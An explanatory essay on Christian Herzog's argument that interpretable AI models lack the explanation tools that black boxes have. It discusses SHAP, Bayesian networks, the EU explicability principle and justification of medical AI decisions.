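# Christian Herzog on the difference between interpretability and explicability in AI ethics

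## What do interpretability and explicability mean in AI ethics?

*On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability* is a seven-page Comment on the ethics of artificial intelligence by Christian Herzog, an engineer and ethicist at the University of Lübeck. The journal *AI and Ethics* published it on 9 December 2021. Herzog argues that AI models whose workings people can follow lack convenient tools for making them understandable to users. Opaque models have such tools, so they can seem easier to understand. He wants researchers to close this gap so that people can use the models they can follow, and do so responsibly.

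Interpretability and explicability both concern understanding what an AI system does. Interpretability is a term from machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns its rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer, and it describes a model. Explicability is a term from ethics. It requires that people can understand the system and that someone is accountable for it, and people may demand this of both the model and whoever runs it.

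Herzog has worked in both engineering and ethics. According to the Ethical Innovation Hub at Lübeck, which Herzog has headed since 2020, Herzog earned degrees in mechatronics and a doctorate in control theory (the mathematics of keeping machines and processes on course) from Hamburg University of Technology, then held a post in medical electrical engineering at Lübeck and earned a master's degree in applied and professional ethics from the University of Leeds. Herzog's research interests include "explainable, probabilistic graphical models", which a person can follow in principle but only with some work in practice. This is roughly the kind of model Herzog worries about in the Comment.

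### White boxes, black boxes and explanations after the fact

Suppose a bank screens loan applications by asking whether the applicant's income is above a certain level, whether they have missed a payment in the past year, and whether they already owe more than six months' pay. Each answer leads either to the next question or to a decision, so anyone can trace a refusal to the answer that caused it and see which other answer would have reversed it. This short decision tree is a white-box model, meaning that it is interpretable by design. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it works from its structure alone.

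White boxes can be much more complicated than this. The 2022 article *Explainable AI* puts Bayesian networks in the same class as simple decision trees and linear regression. A Bayesian network is a probabilistic graphical model, a diagram in which points stand for variables and arrows show which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities at each point. The smallest useful one has a single arrow, say from flu to fever. Suppose one patient in ten has flu, 90% of flu patients run a fever, and 20% of everyone else does too. Then out of 100 patients, 9 have flu and a fever, 18 have a fever without flu, and the chance that a feverish patient has flu is 9 in 27, or one in three. A doctor can inspect every number in this calculation, and one who thinks 20% is too low can change it and work out the consequence. With forty variables the logic is the same, but there is too much arithmetic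 to do at a bedside.

A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow. A familiar example is the phone app that names a dog's breed from a photograph. It typically uses a deep neural network, which passes the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic governed by millions of numerical settings. Publishing all the settings would not help much, so a system can be transparent without being interpretable, as Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainable AI*. One difficulty is that many different routes lead to the same answer. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, give the example of a network that distinguishes zebras from salmon. It might use stripes and gills, or savanna and river, and its correct answers alone do not reveal which. They also mention a well-known classifier that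 recognised huskies by the snow in the background.

A post hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards. For the dog app, it could be a copy of the photograph with the most influential patches highlighted. If the snow is highlighted, that suggests the app responded to the snow. This kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input, here each patch of the image, a score for its contribution to one output. One common method, LIME, calculates these scores by building a simple model that approximates the black box near a single prediction. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that makes AI outputs understandable, mostly through methods like these.

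The scores have limits even when they are correct. *The role of trustworthy and reliable AI for multiple sclerosis*, a 2025 article, cautions that they do not necessarily explain why a feature matters, and that users may need training to read them. For example, a highlighted patch of snow shows which part of the image led to the network's answer, but not what rule connects snow to huskies.

Rizzo and colleagues reject a hard division between models that are interpretable in themselves and models that need explaining afterwards. They hold that every model is explainable to some degree, depending on how much complexity a user can take in. That seems right up to a point, since a decision tree with ten thousand branches is called a white box but is too complex for a user to follow. But the distinction is still useful for models as different as the three-question tree and the breed-naming network.

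### An unsettled vocabulary

Researchers do not use these words consistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors separate "interpretability" from "explainability", while others treat the two as synonyms or the difference as secondary, often based on their own discipline's intuitions. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia who work on AI for text. Seven of them considered the terms interchangeable, but there was more agreement about interpretability, which ten of the 15 took to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, whatever the particular output.

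Even authors who see the difference may not keep to it. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) defines the two words separately but then says it will use them "loosely and interchangeably", as is common in the literature. Long and colleagues do much the same.

The loose usage hides the contrast Herzog is writing about. In the stricter usage, a model is interpretable if people can follow it from its own structure, while an explanation, in the XAI sense, comes from a separate method. Explicability differs from both because it is a principle about how people ought to build and use AI systems.

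### Explicability as a fifth principle

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues proposed that principle in *AI4People* in November 2018. AI4People was a European initiative whose scientific committee, led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, set out to condense the many existing statements on AI ethics. The committee counted 47 principles in six of these statements and compared them with the four principles commonly used in bioethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let people decide for themselves) and justice. The four fit surprisingly well, but they did not cover a demand found in all six documents, that people be able to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for those decisions.

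The documents used different words for this. The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference, used "transparency". The European Commission's ethics advisers used "accountability", and the engineers' association IEEE used both. A House of Lords committee preferred "intelligibility". The Partnership on AI, a body of companies, academics and civil-society groups, wanted AI to be "understandable and interpretable". Floridi and colleagues combined all these terms into "explicability". So "interpretable" was part of the new term from the start, which makes the confusion Herzog warns of easy to fall into.

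They divided the principle into intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", and accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" They wanted both because a small fraction of humanity designs these systems and nearly everyone else lives with the results. Those people need to know what is happening to them, and they need someone to turn to when it goes wrong.

Floridi and colleagues also thought of explicability as the principle that makes the other four workable. Judging whether a system does good or harm requires some understanding of what it is doing. People cannot sensibly choose which decisions to hand over to a machine unless they know how it would act in their place. Justice requires that the people and organisations behind a system answer for a bad outcome, which takes some understanding of why it happened. Accountability therefore depends on intelligibility,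 but it is possible to know exactly how a system reached its decision even when nobody is in charge of it.

The committee recommended that individuals be able to get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how a socially significant decision was made. It also recommended that society base its terms for using AI on reasons that ordinary people, and not only experts who can read the model, can understand. In a separate recommendation on responsibility, the committee called for a redress process that assigns accountability to particular people or organisations, perhaps with an "AI ombudsperson" to investigate complaints.

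Scholars have since disputed whether explicability should be a separate principle, but Herzog accepts that it is. In *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine* (2022), Herzog adopts both parts of Floridi's notion of explicability and argues that explicable algorithms strengthen the other principles in medicine.

### What the European Union's expert group made of it

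The idea moved into policy within weeks. In December 2018 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, convened by the European Commission to write ethics guidelines, published a draft that adopted all five AI4People principles. Under explicability, the group asked that people with different levels of expertise be able to comprehend and audit AI systems, and that developers and operators disclose their intentions. It called explicability a precondition for informed consent. The terms are easily mixed up, as one footnote in the draft shows. There the group credited Floridi and colleagues with a concept that covers "intelligibility" and "explainability", where they had written intelligibility and accountability, although the same footnote also mentions the need for accountability.

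After more than 500 comments, the group presented the final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. It has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence is no longer a separate principle. Explicability in the guidelines means that processes are transparent, that organisations communicate openly what a system is for and what it can do, and that people affected by a decision can get an explanation of it as far as possible. The group reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information.

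The qualification "as far as possible" matters because the group conceded that people cannot always explain why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs led to it. For such black boxes, it named other measures that may be necessary: traceability, auditability and transparent communication about the system's capabilities, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. Traceability means keeping records of the data and processes behind a decision, and auditability means that assessors can examine the algorithm, the data and the design process. How much explicability the group wanted depends on the context and on how much damage a wrong output would do, which is far greater for a parole judgement than for a shopping recommendation.

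These substitutes do more for the accountability half of the principle than for the half concerned with explaining decisions. Good records let an investigator establish which version of a system produced a decision, on what data, and who approved its use, but they do not give a refused applicant the reason for the refusal. The guidelines turn the principles into seven practical requirements, with transparency and accountability listed separately, so an organisation could make progress on one while neglecting the other.

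### How the two come apart

A model can be interpretable without being explicable. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a 2023 article, discusses an opaque AI model that helps a hospital manage admissions. Suppose the hospital replaced it with a Bayesian network of forty variables. The engineer who built the network could trace any result through the tables, as in the flu example. A patient the hospital sent home would see a probability of 0.31 and a threshold of 0.35, and so would the nurse who had to tell them. Perhaps nobody on the staff could say who chose the threshold, or would have the job of defending it. The model would be fully interpretable, but the hospital would have failed on both intelligibility and accountability.

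In the opposite case, an output comes with an explanation but the model is not interpretable. If the same hospital used a deep neural network with a feature-attribution tool, the nurse's screen might show a bar chart of oxygen level, age and previous admissions, which the patient could understand at a glance. The network itself would be as opaque as it was without the tool. Rizzo and colleagues, using terms from earlier work, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. The two properties are independent, so a chart can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. A hospital manager who compared the two products by what appears on the nurse's screen would probably buy the neural network.

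## What does Herzog's paper argue, and does the argument hold?

The hospital manager who buys the neural network because of its bar chart is making the mistake Herzog worries about. The abstract of *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability* compresses the argument into three sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. White-box models are "epistemologically richer" than black boxes, so people can learn more from them, but they are also "more involved" to use.
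2. Black-box models come with "semi-standardized and attractive toolchains", meaning ready-made software that produces explanations of their outputs. White-box models have little to match it.
3. Black boxes therefore seem easier for users to understand than white boxes do.
4. Developers may choose black boxes for that reason.
5. Researchers should therefore build tools that make white-box models explicable, so that people can use them responsibly.

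The step about developers is an inference from Herzog's phrase "a seemingly competitive edge". The others follow the abstract closely.

### One piece of evidence or two?

An example, which is not Herzog's, shows what people can learn from a white box that an explanation tool may miss. Suppose 2% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of those who have it but wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. Out of 20,000 people, 400 have the disease, and 360 of them test positive. Of the 19,600 healthy people, 980 also test positive. So 360 of the 1,340 positive results are correct, and a patient who tests positive has about a 27% chance of having the disease.

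Now suppose the patient's record contains a second positive result. If it comes from an independent test with the same error rates, 324 of the 360 ill people will test positive again, but only 49 of the 980 healthy people will. The chance of disease rises to 324 in 373, or 87%. If a clerk instead entered the same lab report twice, all 1,340 people would have two positive results, and the chance would still be 27%.

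In a Bayesian network for two independent tests, one arrow runs from the disease to test A and another from the disease to test B. If test B's result is copied from test A, the arrow to test B comes from test A instead, and the table at test B gives a positive result whenever test A is positive. A doctor who can read the diagram sees that the second result adds no information about the disease.

A black box can learn the right answer too, if its training records contain the same duplication. The difficulty comes with the explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method that approximates a prediction by a sum:

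g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Here φ₀ is the model's average prediction, with no information about the patient, and each other φ is the score of one input. Each z is 1 if the input is known and 0 if it is missing, so when all the inputs are known, φ₀ and the scores add up to the actual prediction. To calculate the scores, SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

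In the duplicate case, the average prediction is 2%. If test A comes first, it raises the prediction by 24.9 points to 26.9%, and test B then adds nothing. If test B comes first, the reverse happens. Averaging the two orders gives each test about 12.4 points. The doctor sees two equal bars, which look like two pieces of evidence. Someone who read them that way would expect the risk to fall to about 14% without test B, but it would stay at 27%.

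For two independent tests, the bars are also equal, at about 42.4 points each. They are longer because the prediction is higher, but a reader can't tell from the chart whether the second result is a copy.

SHAP's arithmetic is correct here. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores of this additive form meets three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, missing inputs score zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the proof starts from a fixed "value function", a rule for what the model predicts when some inputs are unknown, and that the choice of rule matters.

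If a developer noticed that test B duplicates test A and built a model that ignores test B, Lundberg and Lee's definition would still give test B 12.4 points, because anyone who knows its result also knows the result of test A. A common shortcut that treats the inputs as independent would give test A all 24.9 points and test B none. The doctor could therefore see either chart for the same model and patient.

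### What people can learn from a white box

"Richer" most naturally means that a white box contains knowledge people can examine and put to new uses. *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry* similarly favours Bayesian networks and other transparent models because they encode causal or probabilistic relationships directly and make the size and direction of each factor's effect clearer. The doctor in the flu example can also change the numbers, which the bar chart doesn't allow. At a clinic where 10% of patients have flu instead of 2%, one positive result means a 67% chance of flu.

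In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes a similar difficulty in criminal justice. Many US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. She says COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Because the calculation is secret, they can't tell how much to adjust the score, and Rudin thinks many may not know that the score leaves this out.

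John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that people understand probabilistic networks as well as they think. The blog post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* gives the example of a small network in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet. The network is easy to read because its variables have names like "rain" and "sprinkler", but the mathematics doesn't use those names. If someone replaced them with random strings, the model would work exactly as before, and a reader would have no idea what it was about. For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, which he thinks is no easier for a probabilistic network than for a neural one.

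One reader replied that size matters. A probabilistic model that needs five unlabelled numbers for a task is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000, though the advantage means little when the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion. The source of the labels also matters. "Test A" is a column in the hospital's records, and anyone can ask the laboratory what goes into it. Wentworth's objection is stronger against a network whose variables an algorithm constructed from data.

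Still, it is relevant to the diagnostic example. The arrow from test A to test B is there because a modeller believed the second result was a copy of the first. If the laboratory starts running a genuine second test, the diagram will be wrong until someone corrects it. But because the model is a white box, a person who knows the laboratory can find the error, so "richer" is a fair description of a network of modest size with variables that people recognise.

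### Are white-box models really short of tools?

There is good evidence that tools for explaining black boxes were plentiful when Herzog wrote. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) reviewed 425 sources for methods that help developers apply the five AI4People principles. They sorted the methods by principle and by stage of development, from planning to monitoring. The largest group was for explicability at the testing stage, and most methods in it were statistical, including LIME and SHAP. They suggest that explicability attracts technical fixes because explaining an algorithm's decision looks like a tractable mathematical problem. But their classification has no category for white-box tools, so we can't conclude from it that those were scarce.

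Three years before Herzog, Rudin had already complained that standard machine-learning toolkits had few useful interfaces for interpretable methods. But some white-box software was available even then. Rudin describes CORELS, a program with public code that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. On data from Broward County in Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find a list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list's accuracy was similar to that of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

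A list like this hardly needs an explanation tool, since a judge can read the whole model in a few seconds. The same goes for RiskSLIM's scorecards, which have a handful of whole-number points to add up. Herzog's complaint is about the "more involved" white boxes, such as the hospital's network of forty variables, and neither program helps much with those.

Developers can also apply black-box tools to white boxes. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) that many post hoc methods work on any model. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that an input's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

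Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, recommends combining interpretable models with explanation methods, which Leblanc thinks researchers have wrongly treated as substitutes. A readable model doesn't show everything a user might want to know, such as which training examples influenced it most or how an input would have to change to reverse the result. Explanation methods can calculate these things, and users can check the results against a model they can read. Leblanc also cites some evidence that the explanations improve, from research in which different methods of ranking features disagreed less as the number of features fell.

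Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, go further and argue that interpretable models must be explained. Even a small decision tree could need an explanation. Suppose a bank uses a tree that checks income first and then missed payments, and the bank refuses everyone who has missed one, whatever they earn. If a poor applicant has missed a payment, the path to their refusal includes their income, although a higher income would have made no difference. The applicant could follow every step and still wrongly conclude that they were refused because of their income.

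But running SHAP on the diagnostic network would produce the same two bars of 12.4 points. A doctor who doubted them could look up the arrow between the tests, which a user of the neural network cannot do, but a doctor who saw only the chart would gain nothing from the Bayesian network behind it. Adding the existing tools to white-box models therefore meets only part of Herzog's request. Bayesian networks also need tools that show how variables are related, because those relationships are a large part of why the networks are worth using.

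### Do explanation tools give a false impression?

Rudin's case against explaining black boxes starts from the claim that an explanation must differ from the model somewhere, because one that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Users generally don't know where the two differ. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

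This is most convincing for methods like LIME, which put a simpler model in place of the black box. But an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" may be exactly true of a neural network, and the bank can check it by running the network again with the lower figure. Rudin objects to explanations of this kind on other grounds, for example that the smallest change that would help varies from one applicant to another. In the diagnostic example, too, the problem is that people may misread a correct set of scores.

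People can misread highlighted images in the same way. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two maps of the areas that mattered to a neural network, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the first would probably think the network had recognised the dog for sensible reasons. Leblanc reproduces a more extreme case, in which researchers trained one model on correctly labelled handwritten digits and another on randomly labelled ones. The second model had nothing to learn, but its maps resembled those of the first.

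Martens and colleagues add that approximate SHAP explanations can be unstable, so two runs on the same model and data may produce different sets of important features. They warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which users believe they understand a model when they do not. This is similar to Herzog's claim that black boxes seem more intelligible than they are.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) provides experimental support for it. This user study tested whether people could interpret explanations of machine-learning models and also recognise what the explanations left open. Participants did well at the first task and poorly at the second. They understood feature importance, which gives the extent to which a model relies on each feature, better than the other types of explanation, but they also wrongly inferred from it how features had influenced individual predictions. Although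 the explanations were truthful, the researchers concluded that people are likely to misinterpret highly intelligible ones.

This finding supports Herzog's diagnosis more than the remedy. An attractive display can persuade people that they know more than they do, but an attractive display of a Bayesian network would presumably do the same. The study tested how people read explanations, so it does not show whether they would prefer a black box with a chart to a white box without one.

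### Why developers choose black boxes

Herzog's argument depends on the tools influencing which models people build or buy, and this is the part with the least evidence. The scoping review *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* did find the same loose vocabulary in medicine, where a confused choice could do harm. Leblanc sees signs in publication counts that researchers increasingly neglect interpretable models and explain black boxes instead, but those counts don't show why anyone chose a particular model.

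Rudin lists other plausible reasons, including profit. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but would struggle to sell three rules that fit on a card. Interpretable models also take more computation and more knowledge of the subject to build, and many organisations have no analysts with the right training.

Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP on the premise that complex models often give the most accurate predictions on large modern datasets. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and that they gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the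 data. The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) accept that interpretable models will sometimes be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, but think it better to accept that loss of accuracy than to rely on the "fool's gold" of explanations.

If Herzog is right, a good tool for Bayesian networks should persuade some developers who now choose neural networks to switch. It would do little to change a company that profits from secrecy, or to help a radiology department whose images a small Bayesian network can't handle. For companies that profit from secrecy, Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would complement Herzog's proposal, because a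 hospital required to use an interpretable model would still need its staff to understand it.

### What a tool for white boxes would have to do

For the diagnostic network, a useful tool might display something like "The second result repeats the first, so the risk is still 27%." The software could derive this from the arrows and tables, and the doctor could check it against them. With forty variables, the software would also have to choose which dependencies to mention, and any selection can mislead.

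Developers could test such a tool by giving some doctors the SHAP chart and others the sentence, then asking both groups what the risk would be without test B. That would measure wrong inferences, which is where the user study suggests explanations fail, as well as recall.

A tool that passed would still mainly address how the model works. Morley and colleagues call the existence of tools like LIME and SHAP "at most necessary but not sufficient", partly because the tools don't give people more control over what others infer about them from their data. They want developers to design the whole system, including the people and procedures around the model, to be transparent from the start. Better displays for Bayesian networks would not make the whole system transparent either.

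### Large language models

Herzog's proposal assumes that a white box could do the task at hand. Nobody has a decision tree or a small Bayesian network that can hold a conversation or write software, so the proposal doesn't directly apply to most uses of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It still applies when people use a language model for something a smaller model does well, like estimating a patient's risk from a dozen recorded values.

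Researchers have taken the opposite route and tried to make the black box itself more interpretable. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the usual methods of explainable AI work piecemeal and fail to reveal how a trained system functions as a whole. They recommend borrowing strategies from the life sciences to uncover its functional organisation, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Artificial intelligence* describes one such method, SemanticLens, which tries to identify what each neuron in a model does. This is the labelling problem that Wentworth describes, on a far larger scale. SemanticLens could help test, for instance, whether a skin-cancer model follows the checklist doctors use for suspicious moles. The article describes language models as especially suitable for such work, because researchers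 can use what they learn about individual components to control the model's behaviour.

A language model could also be the tool Herzog asks for. A doctor could type a question about the two test results, and the language model could pass it to the Bayesian network and put the answer into plain words. A black box would then be explaining a white box, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The wording might be wrong, but anyone could check it against the 27% figure and the arrow between the tests in the network.

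## Does understanding how a model works meet the demand for justification and accountability?

A better tool could help a doctor and a patient see why a duplicated test leaves the risk at 27%. The patient could still ask why 27% is a good reason to start treatment, and who will be accountable for the decision if it goes wrong. An interpretable model lets them see how it reached the figure, but that doesn't answer either question.

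A little arithmetic shows what is missing. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, B the benefit of treating someone who is ill, and C the harm of treating someone who is healthy. On average, treatment does more good than harm when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when:

p > C / (B + C)

A patient who considers needless treatment a quarter as bad as the benefit is good has a threshold of 20%, so a 27% risk is enough to justify treatment. Another patient who considers it half as bad has a threshold of 33%, so 27% is too low. Both patients could agree on every number in the network. If the hospital applies one threshold to everyone, somebody has chosen B and C for them, perhaps without noticing, and the network contains no record of who made that choice.

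A transparent rule can also be plainly unfair. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple formula for allocating donor organs that weighs all the accepted factors properly, but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone can understand how the formula works, and understanding it would make them trust it less.

### Herzog's case for explicable medical AI

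In the 2022 article on medicine, Herzog prefers "explicability" to the more common "explainability" because it covers accountable use as well as effective communication. Herzog thinks of explanations as an interface that lets a doctor see the grounds for a recommendation and disagree with them.

Suppose a system recommends weekly injections instead of daily tablets, mainly because the patient has often missed tablets, and it shows the doctor this reason. The doctor asks the patient about it and learns that the tablets were missed during a run of night shifts that has since ended. The doctor now has a reason to reject the recommendation, and the patient can choose the treatment that suits their life. If the system gave no reasons, the doctor could only follow the recommendation or ignore it. Herzog expects explicable systems to strengthen patients' autonomy in this way and to make patients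 more likely to stick to their treatment.

Research also benefits in the longer term. If doctors at many clinics overrule the system for the same reason, researchers learn that a record of missed tablets is a poor guide to what a patient will do next. They can then correct the model or study why people miss tablets. Without the grounds, they would know only how often doctors disagreed with the system. This feedback between practice and research is the main epistemological argument in Herzog's article.

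Both benefits depend on the system showing the grounds it actually used. If a feature-attribution chart exaggerated the importance of missed tablets, the doctor would be disputing a weighting the system hadn't used, and the researchers might correct something that was never wrong. The medical argument therefore favors white-box models, since people can check the displayed grounds against the model.

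### The case for accuracy alone

Herzog wrote the article partly to counter the view that "whatever heals is right", meaning that a medical system needs no explanation if it works. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for relying on accuracy. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found that London and Floridi had come to represent the two sides. They found no consensus or trend towards one.

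London points out that the causes of many diseases are uncertain, and that doctors routinely rely on associations that no theory explains. Rigorous testing has often been a better guide than theories about how a treatment works. Other writers in the review mention paracetamol and many antidepressants, which doctors prescribe without fully understanding how they work. London sees no reason to hold an algorithm to a higher standard, and argues that preferring less accurate models harms patients. In the earlier example, where 400 out of 20,000 people had the disease, a method that detected 85% of cases instead of 90% would miss another 20.

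Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reached a similar conclusion in 2021. On their view, called computational reliabilism, doctors are justified in believing an AI system's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, notes that this depends not only on test scores but also on how developers built and maintained the system and whether experts consider its inputs relevant. A program meant to detect criminality from faces would fail this standard even if it did well on a technical test.

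Critics reply that algorithms differ from drugs because a drug's effect in a trial usually carries over to ordinary clinics, while a model can fail in a new hospital. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but couldn't grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Another critic says that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient led to the prescription, and so can notice when the patient is unlike the people in the trials.

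Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare a patient with the population in a black box's training data, as long as the developers publish that information. They add that a sensible explanation doesn't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. They seem right, since local testing would have revealed the lighting problem in Thailand and an explanation of individual outputs might not have.

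### From an accurate model to a good decision

Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, an accurate model doesn't always lead to accurate decisions. In one study, an AI system identified deceptive hotel reviews with 86% accuracy. People scored 55.5% without its help and 53.9% with it, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another study, 181 professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because the better system made them less careful.

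It is less clear that explanations solve the problem. Buijsman admits that in several studies, standard feature-importance scores made little or no difference to how well people performed. Buijsman thinks the scores failed to give people any real understanding, and a few studies did find less over-reliance when researchers designed explanations for the particular task. But DHInsights reports a study of skin-lesion diagnosis by doctors and lay people which suggests that adding explanations can sometimes do more harm than good. These results are a good reason to test how people perform with a system before adopting it, but a weaker reason to require explanations. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system improves outcomes, there is no outcome-based reason to reject it.

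The other reasons are procedural. Someone who thinks a decision was based on the right facts but bad reasoning can't contest the reasoning if nobody knows what it was. Buijsman also draws on philosophers who hold that people should be able to argue their own case even if doing so wouldn't change the result.

Buijsman proposes ensuring that people can explain the decision, whether or not they can explain the model. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but does not determine whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor can then justify the diagnosis using the test results alone. At one health insurer, an AI system approves the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get reasons from the employee who rejected it.

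This works less well in Buijsman's example from breast-cancer screening, where a radiologist and an AI system examine each scan independently and either can send a woman for further tests. If the AI system alone flagged her scan, nobody can tell her what was suspicious about it. She will get an explanation of the diagnosis, but sending her for tests is also a decision, and it may cause her weeks of worry.

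### Exclusion as a wrong in itself

In *Inexplicable AI in Medicine as a Form of Epistemic Oppression*, Herzog (2022) describes opaque AI systems in medicine as a form of epistemic exclusion, shutting people out of the process that produces knowledge. They make it hard for doctors to reach decisions together with patients or other professionals. Herzog concludes that this exclusion is "also wrong in itself", apart from any effect on health, so the argument would still apply to an opaque system that passed every test of its effect on outcomes.

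Herzog uses the philosopher Kristie Dotson's distinction between three orders of epistemic oppression. Only the third, in which the fault lies in a community's whole way of producing knowledge, can't be reduced to social or political oppression. Treating people better or distributing power more fairly would not be enough to correct it. Herzog says that inexplicable AI may amount to this third kind "under certain conditions", so the claim does not cover every opaque AI system used in a hospital.

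It may apply to some white boxes, though. A patient might know that they can put up with nausea but not with exhaustion, because they look after a small child. If the hospital treats the score as final, a scorecard with no place for that information excludes the patient just as a neural network would, even though they could see exactly how it did so. A doctor who listens and has the authority to depart from the score would include them.

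### Can an interpretable model justify a decision?

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that a medical decision has to fit the patient's values, and that the patient has to be able to see why it does. They argue that even complete knowledge of how an algorithm works generally won't provide this justification.

Their main example is Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter's birth. An algorithm designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by how good they are) recommends palliative care. Her doctor favours chemotherapy and can't explain the recommendation, but follows it because the algorithm does better than doctors on average. Knowing what the algorithm maximises doesn't help Alice much. The algorithm may have predicted that chemotherapy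 would fail to give her six months, or only that she would be uncomfortable, and she would want to respond differently in each case.

A correct recommendation isn't enough to meet the demand for justification either. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years and says, in effect, "Trust me, this is the best option for you." The doctor is correct and the patient has good reason to believe it, but the doctor has still taken over a decision that belongs to the patient.

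They then describe Hal, for whom palliative care really is the better choice. An explanation shows that the algorithm recommended it largely because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. Hal might reject the advice for that reason and end up worse off. They propose a second AI system that would look for good reasons for the recommendation, whether or not the algorithm had used them. For example, it could tell Hal that chemotherapy causes nausea and mouth sores, which he might want to avoid because he loves food. The doctor would check the medical facts, and Hal would judge whether the reasons fitted his values.

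The example depends on our knowing that palliative care is right for Hal. His doctor doesn't know this, and the badminton is evidence that the algorithm may be unreliable. A system that can find plausible reasons for any recommendation could also make a bad one more persuasive. The doctor's check offers some protection, but it would be safer to show the doctor the badminton as well.

Babic and colleagues defend a similar position with a comparison to the courts. An appeals judge examines the reasons a trial judge gave, without trying to find out what really motivated the decision. They accept an exception if the trial judge took a bribe, which concedes that how someone reached a decision can matter even when the stated reasons are good. An algorithm that used a patient's postcode as a stand-in for race might be a comparable case. Babic and colleagues would look for unfair patterns across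 all patients, which could expose the problem, but a single patient would learn little from a justification that never mentioned the postcode.

The claim is hardest to defend when a model's criteria are accepted medical reasons. Babic and colleagues give the example of a simple model that predicts diabetes from age, weight and body mass index, and say that explanation and justification are less of a concern there. If a patient asks why the doctor thinks they are at risk, "because of your age and weight" describes the model's calculation and also gives a good reason. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that explanation and justification coincide when an algorithm weighs things as the patient does, but say that information about the algorithm helps with justification only "by sheer coincidence". The overlap is no coincidence in a white box like the diabetes model, because its designers probably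 chose inputs that doctors already considered relevant.

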